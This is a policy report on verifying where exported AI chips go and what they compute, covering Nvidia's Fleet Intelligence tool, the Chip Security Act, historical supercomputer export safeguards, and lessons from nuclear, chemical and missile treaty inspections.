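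Nvidia designed its Fleet Intelligence software for more than export control. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) lists three functions: it gives a company an overview of its chips around the world, monitors their health and uses cryptography to check their integrity. The software is free, and Nvidia publishes the code. It uses communication delays and telemetry (readings that servers send about their own condition) to assess whether chips are at authorized locations, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). Nvidia gave no figure for the software's accuracy when it announced the tracking requirement.

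The software's reports go first to the operator. Nvidia runs the software as a managed service, so the company can presumably see at least some of the data. BIS becomes involved when it conducts an audit, and nothing in Nvidia's description suggests that the bureau receives a continuous feed.

An audit matters because the software can only report on chips connected to it. An operator who bought 800 H200s and enrolled 700 could show BIS 700 perfect results. Auditors can compare those results with the license and the exporter's list of serial numbers, then ask to see the other 100. Nvidia could make part of this comparison itself, but its chips often reach the operator through server makers and distributors, so its sales records may not show who ended up with them. It also earns money from the customers it is monitoring. To help with these problems, Nvidia says it will keep visiting customers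 after delivery.

The requirement covers Megaspeed's kind of business. It less clearly covers a front company that buys servers only to resell them, which is what prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case. Nvidia's main leverage is its control over supply and support. Earlier in November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners. A provider that buys from unofficial dealers has no partner status to lose, and its chips are the most likely to have an irregular history.

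### Jensen Huang's testimony

Three days after the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee. He had told reporters in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any AI chips being diverted, but when the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, questioned him, he answered, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips." *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) adds that Huang maintained the company had complied with export controls.

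The written testimony was more careful. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect and prevent smuggling, but conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and asked for a partnership with the government. He wrote that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, and promised to keep investigating.

Huang's central claim was that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them or would do so. That could be true even if many chips were diverted, because the claim covers only what Nvidia believed, and a seller can be deceived or fail to ask. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of having "repeatedly lied" to justify sales to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott asked whether such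 companies could keep America's most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight".

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in both chambers in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed an amended version in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Secretary a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer abroad. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, as far as practicable with techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law.

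The bill covers much more than chip tracking, although people often describe it as a tracking requirement. Its definition allows the mechanism to be software, firmware (the basic software built into a device), hardware or something physical, and its examples include periodic audits at the buyer's site. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, statements by companies, and "pings", in which the chip signals its location. Commerce would choose among these methods, and it could put the law into full effect through audits alone, without requiring any chip to report its location.

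The choice would matter especially in China. An audit there needs the ministry's consent and must take place within 180 days of shipment. Pings don't require inspectors to get visas or be escorted, and they could continue for as long as the chip works. But they need a network connection to a verifier outside the company, and the Chinese government could forbid that too.

The bill would also require companies to report to BIS if a mechanism still cannot confirm, after a reasonable time for checks or repairs, that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination. They would also have to report signs of tampering. A voluntary system imposes no such legal duty. Another section would allow but not require Commerce to keep a record of the location and end user of every exported chip the act covers, much like the registry researchers proposed in 2023.

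*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) criticizes two features of the March text. "Periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, so a company could prepare for them. The deadlines are also longer than in the original bill, which allowed 180 days for the first mechanisms. The March text allows a year for those, two years for a study of stronger ones, and up to two more years before Commerce may require them. If the act became law in December 2026, basic mechanisms might not be required until December 2027 and stronger ones until the end of 2030. Rehman has no legal training, but the quoted text supports both points. Commerce could address the first by making its audits random, which the wording does not prevent.

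Congress looks likely to pass the bill as part of the annual defense law. In July, Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported on the move to attach it, along with two other export-control measures aimed at China. Scott first backed the chip measures on the day of Huang's testimony, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The negotiated defense bill, released late on December 8, contains all three measures. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), summarizing Bloomberg, reported that Congress was on track to pass them within days. The defense bill first had to clear the House Rules Committee on December 9 and then pass final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport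 till Kina* (2026). The negotiators may have changed the wording of the March version.

### Objections to tracking

The American chip industry's first objection was that the technology might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing. Nvidia did not confirm this, but a company that requires its customers to verify where their chips are can hardly argue that verification is impossible. A narrower objection remains, because software that works with honest customers may fail against a smuggler who has the machine and plenty of time.

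Nvidia publicly objected on security grounds. In August 2025 it responded to suggestions that exported chips should contain "kill switches" that could disable them remotely. It wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (hidden ways into a device), because hackers could use them too (reported by Export Compliance Daily). The company also had a commercial reason to be emphatic, because on July 31 China's internet regulator had summoned it to explain alleged back doors in the H20, the chip it was then selling in China, and had cited American calls for location tracking.

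A location check does not need a back door. The chip only has to sign a number and send it back, which gives the verifier no control over the chip, and outsiders can inspect published code for hidden functions. Still, any new firmware function can contain mistakes, and a buyer who distrusts the US government may doubt that the chip runs the published code. Buyers with the most sensitive systems also tend to keep them off outside networks, and may find an inspection less intrusive than a permanent connection.

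Location checks also raise privacy concerns. *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, warns that American regulators could learn the location and operating status of servers owned by research institutions in Europe and Asia. It treats American checks on data centers as a challenge to the host country's sovereignty, which is how Chinese officials have long seen inspections. The worry about operating status is well founded for a tool like Fleet Intelligence, which also collects data on the chips' health. Export enforcement needs much less information. A verifier could receive only a signature and a delay, and a company or agency outside the United States could run the reference servers and report only the chips that failed the check. That would protect operators better, but BIS would have to trust another intermediary.

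Sellers fear losing business. Richard Rudometkin, who runs global sales at International Computer Concepts, an American server seller with a regional base in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers there now face "an entirely new layer of compliance". He meant the November licensing rules as a whole, and said it was too early to know whether they would reduce sales. He was positive about the software and said the company would install it if promising to do so helped customers get approval. The software is free, so a small operator's main expense would be staff time, and a faster license could easily be worth more than that.

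### Checking what a chip computes

A chip that stays in Malaysia can still train a model for a forbidden customer. Researchers are trying to produce stronger evidence of what a chip computes than a cloud provider's usage measurements give.

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal also relies on random inspections of chips. In outline, each chip occasionally stores a short fingerprint of a model's weights while the model trains, and the developer keeps a record of the training data, the program and intermediate copies of the model. An inspector later reads the fingerprints from a sample of chips and checks that each one belongs to a step in the record. The inspector then repeats a few parts of the training to check that they lead from one intermediate copy to the next. If the developer had secretly trained another model, that model's fingerprints would match nothing in the record.

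Two honest runs of the same training can give slightly different results, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order. The inspector therefore has to allow for small differences, and a dishonest developer may be able to hide something within them. The inspector also needs trusted computers and access to the training data, which may be the developer's most valuable secret. Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud tested some of these ideas in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). Their methods caught a wide range of false training records, including all the attacks then known from earlier research, but the tests used small models and didn't involve a company trying to deceive an inspector.

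A developer could keep the data secret by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a calculation followed certain rules without revealing its inputs. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), by Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues, describes such a system for training AI models. Checking a proof took a fraction of a second, but producing one took 15 minutes for each training step of an image-recognition model with 10 million weights. At that speed, 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and large language models have thousands of times as many weights.

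Simpler evidence is closer to practical use. Server processors and AI chips can already sign a record of the software they started with, so an operator could prove that a machine had loaded an approved program. But most developers train models with general-purpose software that can be used for almost anything, and approving every program in advance would be impractical for an ordinary cloud company. Neither of the chip rules BIS issued in January and November 2026 requires proof of what a chip computed.

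## Safeguards on exported supercomputers, 1970s to 2000s

American officials once demanded evidence of what an exported computer was running. They began studying such safeguards in the 1970s. By the late 1980s, the United States was selling supercomputers to a few countries it only partly trusted, on condition that the buyer restricted who could use them and accepted outside monitoring.

### CoCom's certificates

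An older safeguard consisted of two forms. In 1949 the United States and its allies created CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep sensitive goods from communist countries. It was an informal body without a treaty, and its members came to include Japan and every NATO country except Iceland, according to the National Academies. Suppose a West German company ordered an American computer:

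1. The company declared the order to its own government, which issued an import certificate. This told the United States that the computer would enter West Germany and would not leave again without permission.
2. The company sent the certificate to the American manufacturer, which used it to support its license application.
3. After delivery, German customs confirmed the computer's arrival on a second form, the delivery verification.
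4. The company sent this form back to the manufacturer, where American officials could ask to see it.

The United States still uses the procedure. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), its main advantage is that the certificate gives the importing government legal control over the goods, on top of any American conditions, so local police can act against a buyer who breaks the promise. But customs officers confirm only that the goods arrived, so a dishonest importer could collect the second form and resell the computer the next day.

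The system also depended on genuine signatures. Yugoslavia, which was communist but outside the Soviet bloc, let only five officials sign its certificates and deposited copies of their signatures with CoCom, according to a declassified paper in the CIA FOIA reading room. CoCom could do little about cheating. It had only 14 staff in the 1980s and no strong powers of inspection or punishment, according to *Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Its members dissolved it in March 1994.

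### What a safeguard plan required

The United States wanted to know what happened to the most powerful computers it exported after they were delivered. The Federal Register's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) lists 36 conditions from which BIS, then called the Bureau of Export Administration, could choose. The buyer signed a safeguard plan accepting the chosen conditions, and the buyer's government certified the plan. The table groups some of the conditions by the questions that a conditional chip sale raises today.

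| Question | Conditions that BIS could impose |
|---|---|
| Is the computer still there? | One secure building, guards around the clock, no move without BIS's permission |
| Who is using it? | Approved accounts only, no access for citizens of seven countries, no outside network without permission |
| For what? | Inspection of programs, a log of every job, a monthly limit on computing time |
| Who checks? | Seller's staff on site, an independent auditor every quarter, an American inspection at short notice at least once a year |

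The controls on software were the most ambitious. Users could write and test a program in a development mode, where guards could inspect it at any time. Before the program could use the computer's full resources, the guards and the seller's staff had to certify that it served an approved purpose. After that, nobody could change it without their approval. The computer also recorded how each certified program behaved, so an inspector could notice if a weather model started running differently.

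These records were far better evidence than a modern cloud provider's usage measurements, because the inspector could read the program itself. They would also have been hard for the buyer to falsify, since only the seller's staff could see or change the source code of the operating system that produced them. The seller did all the maintenance and kept the spare parts locked away. If the buyer broke the rules, BIS could cut off the supply of parts.

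Few buyers would have faced all 36 conditions. Banks, insurers and airline booking systems usually got a shorter list. BIS later posted a model plan, *Sample of a "Standard" Security Safeguard Plan (SSP)*, for a fictional weather-forecasting company. The plan still requires logs and a right of inspection, and it bars remote access unless BIS approves it. But it lets the buyer's own security staff examine the programs and doesn't require anyone from the seller to live nearby. According to *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, BIS asked most commercial buyers only for a signed promise.

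### The Cray in New Delhi

In the mid-1980s India asked to buy an American supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. The United States worried that India, which had set off a nuclear explosion in 1974, might use it to design weapons, or that the technology might reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier. After a year of deadlock, negotiators reached a tentative agreement on safeguards in December 1986. The terms were secret, but The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported a widespread belief that Washington had dropped its demands for American operators and surprise inspections, which India had rejected as violations of its sovereignty.

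The United States and India signed the deal in October 1987. India had wanted a two-processor Cray XMP-24 but settled for the single-processor XMP-14 at $20 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. An Indian minister told the Rajya Sabha (1987), the upper house of parliament, that the two models contained the same technology and identical processors. Supplying the smaller model therefore offered limited protection, because a weapons designer with access to it could do many of the same calculations by waiting longer.

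The main safeguard was control over access to the computer. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that the computer was under direct American security at the weather center in New Delhi until 1994. This is hard to reconcile with the reported concessions of 1986, unless the final agreement was stricter or Americans guarded a machine that Indians operated.

The guards seem to have turned people away. In May 1992 the Times of India complained that Indian scientists had asked to use the computer for "urgent calculations" on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles, and had been refused. Stuart Auerbach described the complaint in a 1993 Washington Post article, reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021). Cray cited the complaint as proof that the safeguards worked. Cray had a motive to say so, because it had another computer to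 sell, but the complaint came from critics of the restrictions, who had no reason to exaggerate how well they worked.

The episode shows that the monitors could stop people who openly asked to do military work. It is weaker evidence that they could catch an approved meteorologist secretly running a colleague's program. They could have done so by reading programs and logs carefully, but neither government seems to have published what the logs contained. None of these accounts reports any misuse of the computer.

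A second sale failed because the governments could not agree on safeguards. Cray had built a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but Washington argued for two years about how to monitor it, and India gave up in December 1992. By then India had spent about the same amount developing its own supercomputer, the Param, which linked as many as 256 small, readily available computers. The latest model was 28 times as powerful as the undelivered Cray, Auerbach reported, and India could use it for nuclear work without anyone's permission.

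Gary Milhollin, who ran a research group opposed to the spread of nuclear weapons, thought this vindicated the policy, since making a pistol at home does not entitle anyone to buy an assault rifle. Cray's trade director replied that the United States had created a competitor. Milhollin was right that a refusal can impose costs and delay, but the United States also lost any chance to see what the institute was computing, and the delay did not last. In 1996 the American company Digital Equipment shipped a supercomputer to the same institute, according to The Washington Post's *Made in America* (1998).

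### Refusing and relenting with the Soviet Union

The United States was more reluctant to rely on monitoring in the Soviet Union. In October 1974 a government review board asked the Pentagon to study whether safeguards could work for several large computers that American companies hoped to sell there. One was an IBM system to handle bookings for Intourist, the Soviet travel agency, according to the Department of Defense's *INTOURIST Reservation System* (1975).

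A few years later, President Carter first favored selling Moscow a Control Data Cyber 76, then changed his mind. Time reported that Defense Department scientists had grown alarmed because the Pentagon and the National Security Agency used an earlier model, the Cyber 74, to break codes and track Russian submarines. Even a small chance of undetected misuse of such a machine could outweigh the benefit of selling it.

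By August 1990 US-Soviet relations had improved, and the Commerce Department licensed the sale of six Control Data mainframes, worth $32 million, for studying the safety of civilian Soviet reactors. The company called them the most powerful computers the West had ever sent to the Soviet Union (*U.S. OKs Mainframe Sale to Soviets*, Los Angeles Times, 1990). The stated purpose was good, but civilian reactor calculations would have been among the hardest for an inspector to tell apart from weapons work.

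### The 1997 law

In 1996 the Clinton administration dropped the license requirement for many computer exports. It measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, and sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 3 contained 50 countries that raised military or proliferation concerns, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Exporters could sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers there without a license, and the exporters themselves decided whether a buyer was civilian.

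Raising a threshold could also remove safeguards from a machine that still worried officials. An American review panel had voted against selling a Cray supercomputer to a secret Israeli site because no American could visit the site. Once the threshold rose to 7,000 MTOPS, the machine no longer needed a security plan and the sale could go ahead, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*.

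In 1997 exporters misjudged some of their buyers and sent several computers without a license to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military user. Congress responded with a law that took effect on November 18, 1997. Exporters had to give ten days' notice before sending a computer of between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in a Tier 3 country, and any of five agencies could insist on a license. The Commerce Department also had to carry out a post-shipment verification of every computer above 2,000 MTOPS sent to Tier 3 countries, licensed or not.

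GAO examined the results in 1999. In a little over a year, exporters notified the agencies of 938 sales. The agencies objected to 101, of which only 16 eventually received a license. Some exporters avoided the procedure by supplying a computer just below 2,000 MTOPS. The inspections went less well. The table covers the law's first year.

| Destination | Computers exported | Verifications completed |
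|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 |
| India | 29 | 20 |
| Other countries | 55 | 20 |
| Total | 390 | 104 |

Commerce told Congress that the results of all 104 checks were favorable. Its officers had also found signs that a distributor had sold two computers to a military user, but Commerce did not count that check among the 104 because it was not yet complete.

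Even 104 checks could have detected widespread diversion if Commerce had been able to choose the computers at random, but China's terms for visits excluded almost half of them. If 20 of the 390 computers had been diverted, 104 random checks would have had a better than 99 percent chance of finding at least one.

The visits also revealed less than a safeguard plan would have. Officers noted the serial number, looked for upgrades and asked who had remote access. They also considered whether security seemed too strict for an ordinary business, though this was a weak clue. GAO told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2000) that such visits could detect and deter the physical removal of a computer but did not verify how it was used. Many of these sales needed no license, so BIS could not require logs or program inspections as license conditions.

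### Overtaken by ordinary computers

Commerce warned GAO that it would soon be unable to visit every computer the law covered. GAO answered that Commerce had no analysis showing when this would happen, but the trend was clear. According to a Bureau of Industry and Security text from about 1999, analysts expected sellers to offer tens of thousands of 2,000-MTOPS machines within months. Companies planned to sell single chips above that speed by early 2000. The law was written for rare machines, but it would soon have required inspectors to visit ordinary office servers.

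The government raised its license threshold for civilian buyers in Tier 3 from 7,000 MTOPS in 1996 to 12,300 in July 1999. Commerce still had to inspect computers above 2,000 MTOPS, including those that no longer required a license after the 1999 increase. GAO reported that the license threshold for countries such as China, India and Russia rose from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002.

Clusters caused a more fundamental problem because buyers could build them from computers too slow to trigger the law. Twenty computers of 1,500 MTOPS each, for example, would have a combined rating of 30,000 MTOPS. Real programs would run more slowly than that rating suggests because the machines have to exchange data, but the Param had already shown that skilled engineers could make such a system useful. No inspector would learn of the cluster, since none of the individual computers triggered the law.

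In April 2006 BIS replaced MTOPS with a new measure and removed the separate section of its rules on high-performance computers, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). In August 2026, *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748* still required a safeguard plan, signed by the end user, with any application to send a high-performance computer to Tier 3. Under the paragraphs on AI chips that follow, applicants must provide a purchase order and the chips' total processing performance. A large AI server might fall under both sets of requirements, but the AI chip requirements don't include a log of jobs.

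### The machine tools that went to Nanchang

A sale of factory equipment shows how monitoring by the seller can work. In 1994 the American aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas was closing a plant in Ohio that had made parts for bombers and nuclear missiles. The company sold machine tools from the plant to CATIC, a Chinese state company that bought equipment for both military and civilian aviation. CATIC was supposed to use the tools to make parts for 40 airliners at a new center in Beijing.

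GAO reconstructed the case in 1996. Defense Department officials doubted that 40 airliners required so much equipment. Commerce did no pre-license check because the center did not exist. On September 13, 1994, the American embassy reported that CATIC had not decided where to build it, and Commerce issued the licenses the next day.

The licenses carried 14 conditions. CATIC had to store all the tools in one place until the center was ready, protect some of them with passwords and fit meters to record running time. One official had pointed out that a meter cannot show what a machine is making. McDonnell Douglas had the right to inspect the tools at any time during working hours and had to report what it found.

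On March 24, 1995, five weeks after the last shipment, the company's staff went to check on the tools. Six were at the Nanchang Aircraft Company, which made fighter aircraft and cruise missiles. The rest were in two places in the port of Tianjin. The largest tool at Nanchang, a press for shaping sheet metal, was later found partly assembled in a building that was designed for it but had no electricity. American officials could not go to Nanchang because China objected to their inspections.

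McDonnell Douglas reported the diversion within two weeks, but the government reacted slowly. After six weeks, Commerce suspended the licenses for four tools that were still outside China. It began a formal investigation after six months, when the Defense Department asked for one. Meanwhile, McDonnell Douglas applied for permission to leave the six tools at Nanchang, where they would make parts for training aircraft and motorcycles. Commerce refused, and the last piece of the press reached an approved factory in Shanghai in August 1996. GAO concluded that the tools had left Nanchang before anyone could misuse them.

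A subsidiary of CATIC later pleaded no contest to giving a false storage address and paid a $1 million criminal fine, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *People's Republic of China Corporate Entity Waives Soverign Immunity* (2001). McDonnell Douglas, which had found the diversion, paid the maximum civil penalty, $2.12 million. Commerce alleged that the company had made misleading statements to get the licenses and so had helped to hide the risk of diversion (*Commerce Department Imposes $2.12 Million Civil Penalty on McDonnell Douglas* (2001)). Boeing (2001), which had bought the company, stressed that prosecutors had dropped the criminal charges and maintained that it had done nothing wrong.

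### From a few large machines to many small ones

Resident monitors can be practical even for large numbers of AI chips, because the staff required depends mostly on the number of sites. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five employees. If a Chinese internet company installed 75,000 H200s at ten data centers, 50 people could keep someone on duty at every site. That is twice the 25 enforcement officials BIS has abroad, but they would cost very little compared with the chips. The 1996 rule is also a model for funding the monitors, since it allowed BIS to require the buyer to hire an independent auditor.

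A resident could not watch every chip the way guards in New Delhi watched one Cray. The 879,868 chips that BIS had approved for China by May 2026 would fill about 110,000 eight-chip servers, about 280 times as many computers as the 1997 law covered in its first year. A diverted server is also much easier to put to use than the press at Nanchang, which needed a special building and was still idle five months after it was discovered. A stolen AI server can be running within days, so finding it five weeks late could be of little help.

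Certifying programs in advance suited a weather center, which runs the same few models every day. It would also suit a cluster that trains one large AI model for several months, because an inspector would have few programs to examine. It would not suit an ordinary commercial cloud, where thousands of customers keep changing their programs.

Sellers also have less leverage now. Cray could insist on doing all the repairs itself, whereas server makers and distributors can maintain machines with Nvidia chips without Nvidia's help. In the 1980s, the United States and Japan agreed on rules for competing to sell India its supercomputer, which limited India's ability to play one supplier against the other. China now has its own chipmakers, so its government would have little reason to accept American guards in its data centers.

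## Verification under nuclear, chemical and missile agreements

Governments that object to American guards have admitted foreign inspectors on other terms. Almost every country accepts inspections under the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The Soviet Union let Americans watch the gate of a missile factory because Soviet inspectors could do the same in Utah. The UN Security Council also set up reviews of individual sales to Iraq and Iran of civilian goods that could help a weapons program. Those reviews are the closest precedents for licensed chip sales.

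### How nuclear inspectors keep track of material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Under a comprehensive agreement, a country without nuclear weapons must put all its civilian nuclear material under the agency's safeguards, including material it made itself. An item-specific agreement is more like a chip license because it covers only listed items, such as an imported reactor and its fuel.

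A country first gives the IAEA the design of each plant, so inspectors know where nuclear material enters, leaves and is stored. The operator records every change in the stock, and the government reports the changes to the IAEA. Inspectors compare these reports with the plant's own records, count or weigh the material and take samples. They may then seal a container and leave a camera running in the storeroom. If the seal is intact at the next visit and the recording shows nothing unusual, they usually do not need to measure the contents again.

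IAEA visits are frequent by the standards of export control. In 2024 the agency carried out more than 3,000 inspections and similar activities at over 1,300 sites. In 2023 its inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

Inspectors work to stated quantities and deadlines. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material that could be enough for one bomb. The "conversion time" is how long a country that had everything else ready would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts. The table gives some of the IAEA's figures. (U-235 is the form of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction.)

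| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| Uranium metal with 20% U-235 or more | 25 kg of U-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months |
| Uranium with less than 20% U-235 | 75 kg of U-235 | 3–12 months |

The IAEA aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium (20 percent U-235 or more) within a month, which is longer than it takes to turn uranium metal into bomb components. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* also argues that the agency's significant quantities are about eight times too high. If so, a country could take enough for a bomb without reaching the threshold.

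The accounts rest on one equation:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock

A store that starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg should end it with 110 kg. If inspectors find 109 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for. In plants that handle powders and liquids, some difference is normal, because measurements are imprecise and material sticks to pipes. The IAEA expects an error of about 1 percent at plants that extract plutonium from used fuel. For a plant that processes 8,000 kg a year, that is an error of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, even without any theft.

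A country's declaration of its nuclear material can be accurate but incomplete. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons program while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was checking Iraq's declared material. The IAEA responded with the 1997 Additional Protocol, which gives it more information and access to more places in countries that accept the protocol.

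### The same ledger in a data center

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium solution because they come in whole numbers. Suppose a data center starts the year with 8,000 H200s and receives 1,600 more. Its records show that it scrapped 60 broken chips and returned 40 to the manufacturer. At the end of the year an inspector counts 9,480, so the missing number is

8,000 + 1,600 − 100 − 9,480 = 20

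Where a site holds only countable items, the IAEA expects no difference between the recorded and counted inventory, and investigates any it finds. Chips are also countable, so measurement error could not explain the 20-chip discrepancy.

A dishonest operator would therefore try to make the records match the count. The IAEA lists several ways to hide a loss of nuclear material, and these have close equivalents for chips.

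| Method | What the data center might do | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Overstate removals | Record 20 stolen chips as scrapped | Ask to see the broken chips |
| Understate receipts | Record 1,580 of the 1,600 deliveries | Compare with the exporter's serial numbers |
| Borrow items for the visit | Bring in 20 chips from another site | Check serial numbers, or visit both sites on the same day |
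| Use dummies | Put weaker chips in the empty places | Test each chip's secret key |

BIS could adopt the second check at little cost. The IAEA already matches the shipments one country reports with the receipts another reports. The comparison would fail if someone at the exporter helped the smuggler, as prosecutors allege happened in the Super Micro case.

No government has set a significant quantity for chips. One candidate is the remote-access threshold of 758 H200s. The deadline for detecting a theft is a bigger problem, because a stolen server can be running within days. By the IAEA's reasoning, someone would therefore have to check every few days. Only cameras, seals or electronic location checks could do that at a reasonable cost, and technicians would have to break the seals whenever they repaired a server.

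Nuclear safeguards also last much longer than American inspection rights in China, which expire after 180 days. They generally continue until the material is used up, too diluted to matter or impossible to recover, or until another country takes responsibility for it. A chip license on the same terms would allow inspections until somebody destroyed the chip.

### When the inspectors lose access

Iran shows how quickly a good inventory of nuclear material can lose its value. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, the United States joined nine days later, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. The agency estimated that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, containing up to 265 kg of U-235, or about ten significant quantities.

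The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that Iran suspended cooperation in July, then agreed on new inspection procedures in September. Iran let inspectors into some undamaged sites but kept them out of others, even with 14 days' notice, and it let them into none of the bombed sites. On November 20 it declared the September agreement terminated.

By June 2026, the IAEA could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was, according to the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Satellite images had shown regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but not what the vehicles carried. Iran argued that the attacks and continuing threats made normal inspections legally and practically impossible. The agency's answer to such arguments was that Iran could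 not suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

The dispute continued in November. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) described an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025 but inspectors had never seen. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reported that four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling". The agency aims to verify highly enriched uranium every month, but it had not done so in Iran for 17 months.

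War makes this an extreme case, but a chip inventory would have the same weakness. If China stopped admitting inspectors and blocked location checks after a crisis, BIS would know only where the chips had been on the day of the last check.

### Inspecting the chemical industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers some chemicals that ordinary factories use in large amounts. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in ink and can be made into mustard gas. Companies that handle listed chemicals above certain amounts declare them through their governments, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit some of these companies.

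According to the American Chemical Society, the OPCW had carried out over 5,500 inspections of all kinds by June 2014 and had visited more than 2,000 of the over 5,000 declared industrial sites. Routine visits are cooperative, and inspectors compare the site with its declaration, so they would be unlikely to find a weapons workshop that nobody had declared.

The convention also bars members from selling some of the more dangerous industrial chemicals, including thiodiglycol, to countries that have not joined. Sales of a less dangerous group to these countries require an end-use certificate in which the buyer's government states the users, quantities and purpose, and promises that nobody will transfer the chemicals. These rules give a country that depends on imported chemicals a reason to join, and only four countries remain outside. An agreement on chips could similarly offer easier trade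 to countries that accepted inspections, much as BIS once offered China.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection anywhere in that country's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote against it within 12 hours. The accused country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. It can negotiate what they see, and it may cover equipment, log off computers or limit them to a few rooms that they pick at random. These limits would suit a data center well, because an inspector could count chips in randomly chosen racks without seeing a customer's data.

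No government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. For years, the United States publicly accused Iran of violating the convention without asking for one. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested one in 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites. A government may hesitate because a request can reveal what its spies know, invite a similar request in return, or clear the accused country if inspectors arrive too late.

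*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies for AI policy, lists the OPCW's power to conduct challenge inspections among the powers that have been crucial to these agreements. This power may have deterred some cheating, but it is hard to know how much because no state has requested such an inspection in almost 30 years. A similar power for chips would probably need to be less politically difficult to use, for instance by letting a neutral agency order inspections itself.

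### Monitors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. It let each country station up to 30 inspectors around the clock at a plant in the other country that had made such missiles or their parts. American inspectors monitored a plant at Votkinsk, Russia, and Soviet inspectors monitored the Hercules plant in Magna, Utah, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA). The monitoring ended on May 31, 2001.

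At Magna, the Soviet team had traffic lights, gate switches and closed-circuit television for checking vehicles leaving the plant, according to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The host country built the inspectors' houses and the visiting country paid for them. The two governments took practical disputes to a joint commission in Geneva. According to FAS's *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, American officials based their decisions on two principles, following the treaty and reciprocal treatment, and the second gave them a strong reason to be reasonable.

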